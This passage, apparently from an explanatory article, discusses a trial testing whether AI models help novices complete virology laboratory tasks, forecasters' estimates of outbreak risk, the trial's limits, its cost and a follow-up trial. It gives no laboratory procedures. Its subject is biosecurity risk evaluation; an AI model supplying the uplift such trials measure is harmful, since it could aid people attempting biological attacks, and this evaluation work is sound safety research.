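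The virologists' forecasts look more accurate on how much AI would help. Their medians imply that AI would make completion about 1.3 times as likely, close to the trial's pooled estimate for the core sequence. The superforecasters' medians imply that AI would make it twice as likely. An expert can therefore be badly wrong about how hard a task is for a novice and still judge reasonably well how much AI would help. This compares only medians, and the pooled estimate is uncertain.

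Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after the forecasters learned the results. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. If a future trial found completion rates of 25% with AI and 5% without, the median forecaster would put the risk at 0.7%. Evaluators rarely use explicit numbers to link a laboratory test to real harm, as the forecasters did here, but nobody can check these forecasts yet.

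### Reasons the real risk could be higher or lower

A determined person would not have to work under the trial's conditions. Participants couldn't study outside the sessions, contact anyone for advice or continue after eight weeks. They had four hours of training in using AI, and some hardly used AI during the trial. In a post for METR, the trial's co-author Luca Righetti points out that such trials measure a model's ability combined with people's ability to use it, and that other developers may need months to build tools that make a new model more useful.

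One reply is that people who used AI more did not do significantly better at cell culture, but this is weak evidence because people who were struggling may have asked more questions. Also, the ban on outside advice applied to both groups. Lifting it might have raised both completion rates without increasing the difference, since someone who can ask a biologist has less need of an AI model.

Other conditions made the work easier than it would be in reality. The researchers provided the laboratory and materials, so completing all three core tasks would not show that someone could set up a laboratory or obtain supplies. They also simplified the cloning task and did not ask participants to combine the tasks into one project. Active Site considers the virus simpler to produce than influenza.

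A more basic objection is that novices may be the wrong people to test. Someone with a biology degree can ask better questions and recognise a bad answer, so a new model may help trained people before it helps beginners. Some members of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had graduate degrees in science. Developers who wait for novices to succeed before adding safeguards may therefore act too late.

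The main argument for testing novices is that there are many of them. If one person in a million would attempt such an attack, a country of 300 million would have 300 attackers, but probably none among its 200,000 biology PhDs. This calculation assumes that trained people are as likely as anyone else to make an attempt, and it leaves out how much more likely they are to succeed. If a novice's chance of success is close to zero, even 300 attempts may add little risk.

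Novices and experts also call for different task decompositions. A novice can fail at almost any step, so the evaluator needs a description of the whole activity. An expert may lack only one skill, and a test that averages over every step could hide that AI supplies it. Righetti says trials with experts will be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is hard to define. Experts also vary more than novices do. Researchers could reduce that problem by having each expert do one task with AI and a similar one without it.

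### Cost and a second trial

The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench cost $2.9 million, so a trial can cost less than a large set of questions. Questions are much cheaper to reuse, but models now often outperform experts on them within months, after which they no longer help to rule out danger.

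Time is a greater difficulty. Setting up the trial took four people more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. Companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Righetti therefore suggests running trials about every six months and using their results to check the quicker tests that companies apply to each model. This schedule assumes that a company can still tighten safeguards after release, which it can't do once it has published a model's weights for anyone to download.

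Active Site has since begun a second trial with newer models, recruiting people for an eight-week term in the autumn of 2026. Its job advertisement, *Research Protocol Technician*, describes work on similar tasks "with or without an AI" and without technical help from staff, so the basic comparison appears to be the same as in the first trial. Active Site does not appear to have published results yet. After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected 7% of an AI-assisted group to complete the core sequence in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% in 2030.

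The new data may also help researchers test agents. MATS's *Active Site*, a page from a research fellowship programme, lists a simulated laboratory among possible projects. The simulation would use records of what participants did and what resulted, so that researchers could quickly run a new model through the same work. The programme also proposes checking the simulation's predictions against real results that researchers had set aside. A task decomposition built from these records would be based on what novices did instead of what experts remember. But if an agent chose an approach that no participant had tried, the records would contain no outcome for it.
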